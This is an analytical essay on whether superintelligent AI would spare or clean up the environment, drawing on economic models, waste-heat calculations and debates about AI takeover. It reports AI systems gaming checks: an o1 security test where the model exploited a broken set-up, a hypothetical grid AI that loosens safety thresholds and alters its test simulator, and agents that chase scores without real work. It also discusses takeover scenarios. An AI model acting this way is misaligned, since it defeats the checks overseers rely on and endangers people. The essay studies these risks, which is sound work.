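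Owning something leads an actor to take its loss into account only if the actor has a use for it. The merged firm takes damage to the wheat into account because it sells wheat, but it has no similar reason to consider the skylarks that nest in the field.

In the example with the filters, suppose that 30 of the 90 units of damage to others fell on crops and buildings, and the other 60 on people's health and wildlife. If an AI took over the crops and buildings and wanted them, its own damage would rise from 10 units to 40. Filters on its machines wouldn't protect crops or buildings, so buying them would leave it with a total cost of 31, against 20 for cleaning up. It would clean up, which would also spare people and wildlife their 60 units of damage. If the AI had no use for the crops and buildings, its own damage would stay at 10, and it would buy the filters as before.

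People themselves might be useful to such an AI. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson the idea of an "encompassing interest". A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but a ruler who expects to tax the village for decades leaves people enough to keep working. Thompson gives the AI a choice between taking *S* now and only *s* in every later year, because people have lost the means and the will to produce, or taking a moderate *T* every year. He writes δ for what a unit next year is worth to the AI this year, a number between 0 and 1. Restraint pays if

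δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

In Thompson's version for pollution, the AI chooses between polluting a lot and polluting a little. Suppose heavy pollution earns it 100 this year but only 20 every year after that, because it makes the workforce ill, while light pollution earns it 60 every year. The AI will choose light pollution if its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. He expects a superintelligence to be far more patient than that, because an AI with backups has no natural lifespan.

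This gives an AI with no concern for people a reason to limit its pollution, but only while it needs them. The yearly take falls from *S* to *s* only because nothing replaces the lost workers, and a patient AI would also have time to build machines that did their work. Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better at everything might leave zinc to people and keep its own processors for harder problems. It would have reason to do so only while people's output was worth more to it than the land, energy and clean air they used.

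The "sustainable" level of pollution in this model is also whatever level sustains people's output, which might not sustain otters or people too old to work. The AI would choose sealed housing, another form of local protection, if it kept the workers healthy for less than a cleanup would cost.

### Many AIs sharing the same air

A world with many AIs, or many companies run by AIs, brings back the problem of the factory and its neighbours. Clean air is then a common-pool resource, a shared stock that each user can deplete at the others' expense. Suppose ten AI-run companies draw the same air into their cooling systems. A scrubber costs the company that fits it 3 units and saves each of the ten companies 1 unit of damage. If all ten fit one, each spends 3 units and saves 10. But a company's own scrubber saves it only 1 of those units, so it is 2 units better off without one, whatever the other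 nine do.

An AI that valued clean air for its own sake might count more of the benefit of cleaning up, and some such AIs would install a scrubber regardless. But an AI like this would value the air just as much if someone else cleaned it, so it would have a reason to wait. It would also spend resources on cleanup while its rivals could put theirs into growth.

Rivalry between AIs could limit how much each one takes from people. In another of Thompson's scenarios, several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move part of their production from one territory to another. An AI that takes too much loses its workers. The risk of losing workers might also limit pollution that stays in one valley, but not carbon dioxide, which people can't escape by moving.

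In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), the ecologist Salvador Pueyo imagines superintelligence arriving in an economy where governments leave nearly everything to markets. He assumes that engineers have already learned how to give an AI the goals they intend. Companies grow mainly by reinvesting their earnings, so those that pay less in wages, dividends and taxes grow faster. Over time, AI-run companies with no human owners to pay would displace the others. In Pueyo's account, nobody has to program an AI to pursue growth, because competition eliminates companies that pursue other goals.

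Pueyo expects these companies to be extremely efficient. With advanced enough technology, he argues, nearly every shortage becomes a shortage of energy, since even minerals scattered through the environment can be recovered with enough energy. But he doesn't expect efficiency to protect the environment, because of the rebound effect. When a company learns to make a product with half the material, the product gets cheaper, and the company may make so much more of it that total use of the material rises. A company that exists to grow would put all its savings into growth. He calls the likely result "generalized ecological disruption".

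Pueyo's companies might still cooperate on shared problems, such as limits on resources. Superintelligent AIs may well be good at this, because ten parties that could negotiate in seconds and monitor one another's emissions would find it far easier to bargain than Coase's households. This is perhaps the best reason to think that AIs would clean up pollution that harmed them all. But Pueyo points out that companies which solved their shared problems would have no reason to give up resources for people's use. An agreement among ten AIs would cover pollution that corroded their cooling systems but could leave out pollution that gave people asthma.

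Pueyo describes his scenario as a political extreme, with almost no social limits on markets and no technical limits on companies. It shows what one pressure would lead to if nothing opposed it, so it can't establish how likely that outcome is. He also says it is unclear whether the whole economy would grow as fast as possible if every company tried to maximize its own growth. As a remedy, he proposes degrowth, a deliberate move to a smaller economy that rewards companies for serving the common good.

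*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), describes a similar outcome that happens more gradually. In the story, companies buy software that helps their managers make decisions. It works so well that it replaces the managers, and companies that refuse it fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, forming what Critch calls a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People receive so many cheap goods that it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time they realise that the companies' aims don't include human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, then gradually run out.

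In terms of the cleanup rule, losing these resources does little damage to anything the companies value. Critch tells the story three times. The first version starts with automating the managers, the second starts with the engineers, and the third also lets the banks adapt. All three end the same way, and he concludes that competitive pressure to produce is the cause, regardless of which company takes which step. In the third version, countries with loose regulations attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries loosen their rules or lose importance. If only one country introduced Pigou's tax, it would face the same choice.

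The companies begin with human shareholders, who need to breathe. An AI that served them well would protect the oxygen if its own company's conduct decided whether there was enough. But one company that slowed down would lose business and save very little oxygen, so even a loyal AI might advise its board to carry on while pressing for an agreement among all the companies. How the story ends therefore depends on whether such an agreement comes in time. Critch proposes reducing the competitive pressure and building ways for companies to cooperate, as well as giving each AI better goals.

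### What the formal models find

Pueyo and Critch both describe economies that people no longer control. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Environment through Technical Change* (Pham and Le, 2024) is about an earlier stage, when AI is still a research tool with no aims of its own. It starts from a 2012 growth model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. In that model, an economy makes one final product from clean and dirty inputs, which can replace each other. Scientists improve the machines in whichever sector promises more profit. Dirty production damages the environment, which regrows at a fixed rate, and a disaster happens if environmental quality falls to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that if clean technology starts far enough behind, a disaster is certain without government action.

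Pham and Le add AI that makes research more productive. They let AI's usefulness grow as *e*^(3*kt*) in the clean sector and *e*^(*kt*) in the dirty one, where *t* is time and *k* sets the speed, based on an earlier estimate that clean production benefits three times as much from AI innovation. Over time, AI makes switching to clean research more attractive. But all the scientists begin in the dirty sector, so only dirty machines improve, which makes staying there more profitable.

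One theorem shows that the switch from dirty to clean research can't happen after a certain date. If every scientist is still doing dirty research by then, they will all keep doing it, and the environment will eventually collapse. AI may bring about the switch before that date, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Another theorem shows that if the environment starts in good enough condition, a large enough tax on the dirty sector or subsidy for the clean one prevents the disaster. The policy can be temporary, because once clean research is far enough ahead, profit keeps scientists working on it.

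The paper's main conclusion is that AI is unlikely to prevent a disaster alone, but its simulations are more encouraging. They use four forecasts of how much AI will add to economic output in ten years, and define disaster as 6°C of warming.

| Forecast of AI's addition to output | Disaster without policy? | Years of policy needed to guarantee the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | yes, after about 125 years | 100 |
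| 7% | no | 15 |
| 33.2% | no | 8 |
| 64.4% | no | 7 |

Only the lowest forecast ends in disaster, and an economy with superintelligence is unlikely to match that forecast. Under the two highest, research shifts to clean technology almost immediately. However, much of this depends on the assumption that AI's advantage in clean research keeps growing forever. The model also assumes that the clean sector does no damage, however large it becomes, which rules out the kind of harm Pueyo expects from growth. Nor does the model include any cleanup. Temperatures return to their pre-industrial level because the environment repairs itself, but lead in a riverbed would not clear on its own. The results therefore support the hope that AI would speed up abatement, but they provide no evidence about remediation.

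*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Gabor Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models AI agents with aims of their own. The model includes a harm that works much like pollution, though pollution isn't its subject. Companies hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent cares partly about its company's profit and partly about a score that is worthless to the owner, such as one earned by passing a test without doing the work behind it. As the agents divert more capacity to chasing scores, a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. Each agent barely affects that risk, so none of them takes its own contribution into account.

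Market prices restrain the agents to some extent. When the agents neglect useful work, companies need fewer employees and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. But the risk of disaster weakens this restraint, because a disaster would cut profits but not the scores. An AI whose machines were protected by filters would be in a similar position, since pollution would ruin other people's assets but not its own.

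Pinter finds that when all the companies are in one industry, they usually buy too much AI capacity. In his numerical example, they choose 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people. A small charge on capacity, much like Pigou's tax, can correct this. With two industries, the charge can backfire. In one example, charging the first industry makes people better off, but charging the second makes them worse off, because expanding the second draws AI in the first back to useful work. Taxing something merely related to a harm is riskier than taxing the harm itself, but governments that couldn't measure an AI's pollution might have to do it.

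Pinter also tests a version of the single-owner argument by letting one controller direct the AI agents of many companies. This controller takes into account that its own diversion makes a disaster more likely for all of its companies, which gives it a reason to hold back. But it also takes into account that diversion lowers wages across those companies, so it loses less income by neglecting useful work than a small agent would. Depending on which effect is larger, putting more companies under one controller can reduce the harm or increase it. Even where it reduces the harm, the controller is protecting its companies' income and would have no reason to prevent a loss that fell only on people outside them.

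## What it would cost an AI to spare the Earth

An AI could damage the planet just by growing, as the automated companies in Pueyo's and Critch's stories do. The damage would depend on how much industry it built and where. Whether the AI held back would depend partly on how much growth it had to give up. We can use physics to estimate the damage fairly well, but estimates of the lost growth are much rougher. Several people who have made such estimates think the loss would be tiny, but they disagree about whether an AI would accept it.

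### An economy that builds its own workers

Industrial expansion here means very fast growth of factories, power plants and computers that AI builds and runs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated its speed from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Today a new factory is useful only if someone can staff it, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An economy that could manufacture robot workers could put nearly all its output into growth. Binder finds that such an economy could double its physical output roughly every year with 2017 production methods and no new technology. Growth would be slower at the start, when electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

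Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, and he thinks their effect on the climate would limit their use before supply did.

AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast published in 2025, describes what such growth might look like. Its AI runs a robot economy that grows "too fast to avoid pollution". The economy fills special industrial zones and large parts of the ocean, then covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. The forecast supports its growth rates with comparisons, for example that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. A fictional scenario can't show that any of this will happen, but it illustrates how an AI could wreck the prairies without any hostility toward them, because it had run out of other places to build.

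### The waste heat sum

Even an industry that emitted no smoke or toxic chemicals would warm the planet. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. It absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates roughly the same amount. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If *S* is the sunlight absorbed and *W* is the waste heat, the temperature *T* at which the Earth radiates therefore rises to

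*T* × (1 + *W*/*S*)^(1/4).

*T* is now about 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. Adding 1% to the absorbed energy raises *T* by about a quarter of 1%, which is 0.6 °C. The surface is warmer than *T* because of the greenhouse effect, but it would warm by roughly the same amount.

A terawatt is a trillion watts, and a petawatt is a thousand terawatts. The table's last column assumes that energy use keeps growing at 2.1% a year, the average rate between 1964 and 2024.

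| Waste heat | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming without feedbacks | Doublings from today | Years at 2.1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts (today's energy use) | 0.017% | 0.01 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 petawatts | 1% | 0.6 °C | 5.9 | about 190 |
| 12 petawatts | 10% | 6 °C | 9.2 | about 300 |

Waste heat is trivial today and would remain so for generations at the usual rate of growth. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach 1.2 petawatts in six years and 12 petawatts a little over three years later. The warming would probably be two or three times larger than the heat alone would cause, because warm air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and because melting ice exposes darker ground and sea.

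Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, similarly find that waste heat would make any Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years if its civilisation's energy use grew by 1% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that the Earth would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years if all human energy use grew by 15% a year. That is roughly the recent growth rate of data centres, which used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If only data centres grew that fast, the Earth would reach boiling point in a little over a century.

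These dates also depend on where the energy comes from. Coal, nuclear fission and fusion add new heat, as does sunlight that an AI collects in space and beams down. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore treats solar and wind power as safe in this respect. But panels need land. At an average of 40 watts per square metre over day and night, generating 1.2 petawatts would take an area the size of Africa, and 12 petawatts would take twice all the land on Earth. An AI that kept growing on the Earth's surface would have to overheat the planet, cover it with panels, or do some of both. It could avoid this by moving its industry into space.

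### A countdown of 6.5 years

A sequel to that paper, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), argues that accumulating heat will breach critical ecological limits much sooner, in less than 6.5 years, unless societies change radically.

They set the limit at 1.5 °C of warming and put the world 0.3 °C below it. They estimate that the Earth takes in 4.76 × 10²³ joules for each degree it warms, so warming by another 0.3 °C would take about 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, it would reach the limit in 6.5 years.

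That surplus is about 690 terawatts, some 35 times humanity's energy use. Greenhouse gases cause most of it by trapping heat that would otherwise escape, and hardly any of it is waste heat. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge this and call AI's own heat "currently a minor factor". If every data centre shut down tomorrow, the drop in waste heat would extend the countdown by about four hours.

The paper also suggests that uncontrolled AI growth might shorten the countdown to four or five years. To do that through waste heat, AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 terawatts, starting now. That is ten to twenty times the world's present energy use. Binder, by contrast, expects electricity generation only to double in the first four years of an industrial explosion.

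The 6.5-year figure also depends on the estimate of how much heat it takes to warm the Earth, and it implies warming of about 0.46 °C a decade, well above the recent rate of roughly 0.27 °C. Zhu and Zhu treat 1.5 °C as the point where ecosystems collapse irreversibly, but nobody has shown that the whole biosphere would collapse there. Governments adopted that figure as a target because the risks grow with warming, and some coral reefs and ice sheets may pass a point of no return near it. The countdown is a pessimistic forecast of when greenhouse gases will take the world past 1.5 °C, not an estimate of how long an AI's industry could grow before its own heat became dangerous.

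### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has far more resources. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, imagines that they surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson shell. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so leaving a gap in the shell for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up that fraction of the Sun's energy.

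Yudkowsky puts the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune at $170 billion, and the same share of it is $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he doesn't send it to everyone who would like it. He might well spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would. Likewise, a superintelligence with no interest in the Earth has no reason to spare it, even if doing so would take few of its resources.

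Yudkowsky also doesn't expect people to be able to buy the sunlight. He argues that the theory of comparative advantage, which Thompson relies on, applies only if both trading partners continue to exist. The theory doesn't show that people could make more with the Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could. Horses, for example, lost their jobs when engines became a better use of the money spent on hay.

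An AI might be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that if a company's AI went off to live on one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, in which the computer it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a fault in the test's set-up, used it to start the computer and obtained the secret text. This is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but a persistent problem-solver might still stop once it had solved the problem. Yudkowsky's point about companies is stronger, because even if a hundred AIs took little sunlight, a single ambitious one could take the rest.

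### A month's delay

A Dyson shell would come late in an AI's growth. Before then, sparing the Earth would mostly delay the AI. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all life that originated on Earth, and notes that the biosphere holds a lot of energy. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that the by-products of rapid industrialisation were a much bigger threat than any harvest of the biosphere. The figures that Benson-Tilsen and Soares used for the real Earth support him, because the plants on an average square metre hold only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight.

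Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. During the delay, some distant galaxies would move permanently out of the AI's reach. But for an AI that could keep expanding for ten billion years, a month's delay would take up only about one part in 120 billion of that time. Christiano estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. He argued that with so little to gain, even a very weak preference for or against people's survival would decide whether the AI killed them. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is around $100, and human societies spend far more than that on protecting nature.

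Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, assumes that AIs have seized power against their makers' wishes and asks what would happen to people and the planet. He expects industrial expansion to kill everyone if the AIs have no motive at all to prevent it, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But he thinks preventing it would be cheap, and he ranks the options by cost:

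- Preserving the Earth would probably cost less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources.
- Keeping people alive in shelters, while industry destroyed the biosphere outside, would cost less.
- Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers might cost only a trillionth.

An AI that wanted only to keep people alive would therefore choose shelters or scans. Shelters would protect the people inside but leave the air outside just as bad.

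In a reply to a commenter, Greenblatt puts the delay from preserving the Earth at under three years, and probably under one. Binder's work suggests it could be longer. He estimates that, at today's production costs, an automated economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Six doublings would then take twelve years instead of six. An AI with better technology, or one that soon moved its industry into space, would lose less time. But even a six-year delay is less than a billionth of ten billion years, so Christiano and Greenblatt could be badly wrong about the delay and still be right that a patient AI would hardly notice it.

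### When a small motive isn't enough

Greenblatt describes three situations in which an AI with a slight wish to keep people alive would let industry kill them anyway. These situations apply at least as much to a slight wish to preserve the Earth, since preserving it would require the AI to give up more.

The AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by nearly 1%, which is millions of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to seize power in the first place and more reason to accept a deal from people.

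Several AIs might be racing one another and unable to agree on a pause. If each one's industry doubled every year, an AI that paused for a month would be about 6% smaller than its rivals, and one that paused for a year would be half their size. An AI that waited alone might therefore lose a war, even though AIs as a group could wait with almost no loss. Christiano thought conflict of this kind was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Binder similarly doubts that a government ban on the robots would hold, because another country could build them and become vastly richer.

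The AI might also never get around to sparing the Earth. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even ones that take little effort. Someone might gladly pay a penny to save a particular old oak but never find out how to do so. Greenblatt thinks this kind of neglect is plausible but unlikely for an AI, partly because an AI running a huge industrial programme might be better placed to deal with small matters.

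A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objects that a billionth of everything an AI could reach is still an enormous amount, perhaps including whole galaxies. The size of that amount doesn't matter if the AI sets aside a fixed share of its wealth for the Earth. But if it values the Earth at a fixed amount, say a thousand stars, it will give the Earth up as soon as sparing it means losing more than that. Likewise, the AI in the earlier example valued the lake but gained more by stripping it. Whether a slight preference can save the Earth therefore depends on which form it takes, and nobody knows how to predict that for a superintelligence.

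Greenblatt estimates a chance of perhaps 85% that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 70% that they would have such a motive and it would be enough. He estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity. All of these figures assume that a takeover has already happened, and he describes his notes as low-effort and speculative. The figures are also about people's survival, and the Earth's chance of surviving must be lower if some of the AIs in his 70% would keep people alive in shelters without preserving the Earth.

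### Where a small motive might come from

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* reprints an exchange between Christiano and Soares about whether AIs would have such motives at all. Christiano defines kindness as caring about what weaker beings want, even when they have no power to insist on it. He argues that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, would give well over a millionth of their resources to it. Humans have many messy preferences, and among a trillion of them a few are likely to be kind. He thinks an AI's preferences would probably be messy too. Developers also train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the AIs for seeming kind.

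Christiano objects to how confidently Soares and Yudkowsky expect everyone to die, but he still gives an AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

Soares concedes that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI used even a trillionth of its resources to satisfy their preferences in just the right way. But he thinks few ways of satisfying them would turn out well. An AI might grant people whatever they wished for, for example, and only the most careful would survive. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences meant letting the baby grow up.

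Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping them develop into beings who understood friendship. An AI might likewise pass over what people wanted, even if providing it took few resources, because it preferred a related alternative.

An AI could act on a slight fondness for the Earth in even more ways than on a slight fondness for a person. It could leave the planet alone, clean it, turn it into a garden or preserve a scale model. Soares's argument weakens the case for expecting any one of these outcomes, including the clean planet. But it doesn't establish that an AI would have no such fondness, and Soares says he isn't sure he would put his confidence above 90%.

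### Pandas and earwigs

In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would probably have strange desires of its own and no humanlike love of nature. They are replying to the common hope that AIs would look after the Earth, or humanity, as conservationists look after nature. They add that even if an AI did have a humanlike love of nature, the results might disappoint people.

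Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human conservation is selective. People campaign for pandas, but few campaigned for the giant earwig or the gastric-brooding frog before they died out. Many would happily eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Others want to change nature as well as protect it, such as by altering screwworm flies so that their larvae no longer eat living animals. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a similar drive to conserve might keep humans but alter them to remove loneliness or music.

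An AI that cleaned up pollution with the same mixture of motives would probably do it unevenly. It might restore a coral reef because it found reefs interesting but leave heavy metals in a mudflat. It might remove the mosquitoes from a marsh along with the pesticides. Whether people benefited would depend on where they lived.

Still, conservationists have kept some species alive that farmers and builders would otherwise have wiped out, and Christiano uses much the same record to argue that intelligent beings tend to care a little about weaker ones. The two sides agree that people protect nature partially and inconsistently, but they disagree about whether an AI would inherit even this limited concern, which depends on how developers train it.

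### Leaving the Earth alone and making it better

Sparing the Earth is a weaker demand than repairing it. A hiker who would never drop a bottle in the woods may still walk past one that someone else dropped. An AI could likewise refuse to destroy a living planet but feel no need to improve it. It could move its heavy industry into space, preventing new pollution, and leave the old mercury in the lake beds.

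Several of the motives in this dispute would give an AI a reason to protect the Earth but not to clean it. An AI might respect whatever was there before it arrived. It might spare humanity because it expected to meet aliens who would trade for living humans, a possibility that Greenblatt takes seriously, but those aliens might not care whether the rivers were clean. An AI that was kind in Christiano's sense would care what people wanted, and many people want clean water, so it would have a reason to provide it.

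If an AI wanted a clean Earth, the energy required would probably not stop it. A billionth of the Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ watts, three times the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Using that much power on the ground would nearly boil the oceans.

An indifferent AI would have no reason to spare the Earth, however few resources that took. If an AI had a slight preference, what it wanted would matter much more than how strongly it wanted it. An AI that wanted to keep people alive would build shelters, one that wanted to leave the Earth as it was would leave it polluted, and only one that wanted something like clean air and water would clean it up. Even then, the AI might put the work off, because its machines would keep improving and the job would take fewer resources each year. A delay of fifty years would mean little to an AI that planned for billions, but many of the people drinking the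 water would die before the cleanup was finished.

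## What happens if people tell an AI to clean up

If the AI does whatever people tell it to, its own motives don't matter, and it won't delay the cleanup unless someone tells it to. But people still have to describe the result they want, and someone with the authority and the money has to give the order.

### A quarter of the oxygen

In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives an example of a badly specified goal. Someone asks an AI to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The AI finds a catalytic reaction that does this very efficiently but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people suffocate over several hours.

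Losing a quarter of the oxygen probably wouldn't suffocate people, because those at sea level would still get about as much in each breath as people in Bogotá get now. But the argument works equally well with a reaction that uses up two-thirds.

Russell contrasts this with asking a person to fetch a coffee. The request doesn't mean that fetching coffee is now their mission in life, or that they should kill everyone else in Starbucks to get it before closing time. The person already knows that other things matter, but an AI with a fixed objective considers only what its designers included in that objective.

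The designers could add the oxygen to the things the AI must protect. Russell replies that the reaction might then poison the fish, and if they added the fish too, it might kill the seaweed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a version of this. In its model, people care about several features of the world, but the AI's objective covers only some of them. Physical limits stop anyone from raising every feature at once. If the AI pursues its objective as far as it can and settles on a final state, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose the objective omits fish. If any fish were left, the AI could give up a few of them to gain a little more of something in its objective, so it would not yet have reached a final state.

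The paper's example is a system that recommends content, with four features whose squares can't add up to more than 100. The same rule can describe a sea. Suppose people value its chemistry, oxygen, fish and seaweed equally, and none of these can fall below zero.

| What the objective covers | Chemistry | Oxygen | Fish | Seaweed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the AI starts) | 1 | 5.74 | 5.74 | 5.74 | 18.2 |
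| chemistry | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| chemistry, oxygen | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| chemistry, oxygen, fish | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 |
| all four | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each feature added to the objective helps, but with three of the four included, people are still worse off than if they had never asked the AI to clean up. A real sea has far more than four features that matter.

A real cleanup might go better than the model. In the model, more of one thing eventually means less of another, but less acidic water would probably be good for fish. The AI in the model also never stops pursuing its objective, while people could tell a real AI to return the sea to its 1850 acidity and then stop. It might still use up the oxygen in the process.

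In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much people would have to specify to be safe. They agree that designers can usually rule out a failure once they have noticed it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In one of their examples, an AI maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and the grid shuts down to protect itself, so the AI loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator that engineers use to test the grid.

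The paper proves that a safe objective has to contain a minimum amount of information about what people want. The AI needs fallbacks because nobody knows beforehand which acceptable outcomes will be achievable, so the minimum is roughly the information needed to pick out one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of fallbacks. For a coding agent, the paper suggests that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that there might be millions or billions of fallbacks.

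Those figures are guesses. The basic proof also assumes that you can't infer how people feel about one outcome from how they feel about another, although anyone who objects to dead fish will probably object to dead seals. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes and still expect an enormous number. But their extension allows no generalisation from one group to another, and a language model trained on much of what people have written can probably generalise between some groups.

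They also find that limiting an AI's abilities makes a poor objective much safer. A weak AI told to fix the sea would probably just fail. With the right limits, an AI can even do more good than having no AI. But people want a superintelligence for a cleanup because of the abilities these limits would restrict. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* raises the same worry, that constraining an AI might accidentally remove its ability to find the solution.

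### Which environment to restore

An AI that understood people perfectly would still have trouble with an order to "restore the environment", because people mean different things by it. The Norfolk Broads, a group of shallow lakes in the east of England, are flooded pits that medieval villagers dug for peat. An AI told to restore the landscape of 1900 would keep the lakes and remove the fertiliser that has washed into them since, but one told to restore the landscape of the year 1000 would fill the lakes in, which would remove the boatyards and the bitterns.

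Even after people chose which year's conditions to restore, an AI would still have to decide which species should benefit. Settlers brought brown trout to New Zealand in the nineteenth century. The trout eat native fish, but they also attract anglers, who pay guides. An AI restoring a river there would have to choose between the native fish and the guides' livelihoods.

Two kinds of cleanup can conflict. Sulphur particles from burning coal and ship fuel damage people's lungs, but they also reflect sunlight, which currently offsets about 0.4 °C of warming. An AI told only to clean the air would remove these particles and make the planet hotter.

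### Telling the AI to behave well

People could add a general instruction to act decently instead of listing everything they cared about. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested something like this on nine language models. Each model drove two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used two units of fuel. The tractors had plenty of fuel. Hitting a rock used ten units and dented the tractor, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks.

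In one version, Brazilek and colleagues told the models that their score would depend partly on their morality, without defining morality. Five of the six reasoning models then drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without that line, all six drove over more than 84%. But the effect was fragile. When the researchers added four sentences about how the tractor worked, the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over rose from 3% to 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's share rose from 4% to 39%. Adding filler of the same length had no effect.

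All nine models also spared farm animals more often than wild ones, though nobody had asked them to. This was a game, and the models may have treated it as one. Still, the orders for a real cleanup would contain far more than four sentences about machinery, and wild animals are much of what people would want the cleanup to save.

In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would ask before using up the oxygen, because it wouldn't know whether people minded. It would also let people switch it off, because they would want to do so only if it was doing something they disliked.

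This works well for the oxygen, because nearly everyone would give the same answer, but it would help less with the trout, where the answer would depend on whom the AI asked. Russell also points out that a machine can satisfy people's preferences by changing them. An AI that had to make a town happy with its river might persuade the townspeople to like brown water if that were easier than cleaning it.

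Getting an AI to ask also takes the right training. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes training small AI agents on examples of mistakes, but none of them learned to ask which contact the user meant when the task left this unclear. The paper also surveys earlier work on language-model agents, and finds that researchers have mostly tested agents for unwanted actions after training and have done less to train them to avoid those actions.

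### A penalty for side effects

Another proposal is to reduce the AI's reward whenever it changes the world more than it needs to, so that nobody has to list the bad changes. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces a measure called attainable utility preservation, which estimates how much an action would change the AI's ability to pursue a set of other, "auxiliary" goals.

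For each auxiliary goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the AI could do at that goal from now on if it took action *a* in situation *s*. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The scale is the AI's total ability if it does nothing:

Scale(*s*) = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

If *R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for the task, the AI instead maximises

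*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*),

where λ sets how cautious it is.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are catching fish, growing wheat and making glass, and the AI would score 10 on each if it did nothing. The reaction that uses up the oxygen would lower these scores to 1, 4 and 7. The penalty is 9 + 6 + 3 = 18, and dividing by the scale of 30 gives 0.6. If fixing the sea earns a reward of 0.5 and λ is 1, the reaction is worth −0.1, which is worse than doing nothing. Scattering crushed limestone in the sea might earn only 0.3 because it works slowly. But if it changes two of the scores by 1 each, it is worth about 0.23, so the AI chooses it even though nobody told the AI to protect the oxygen.

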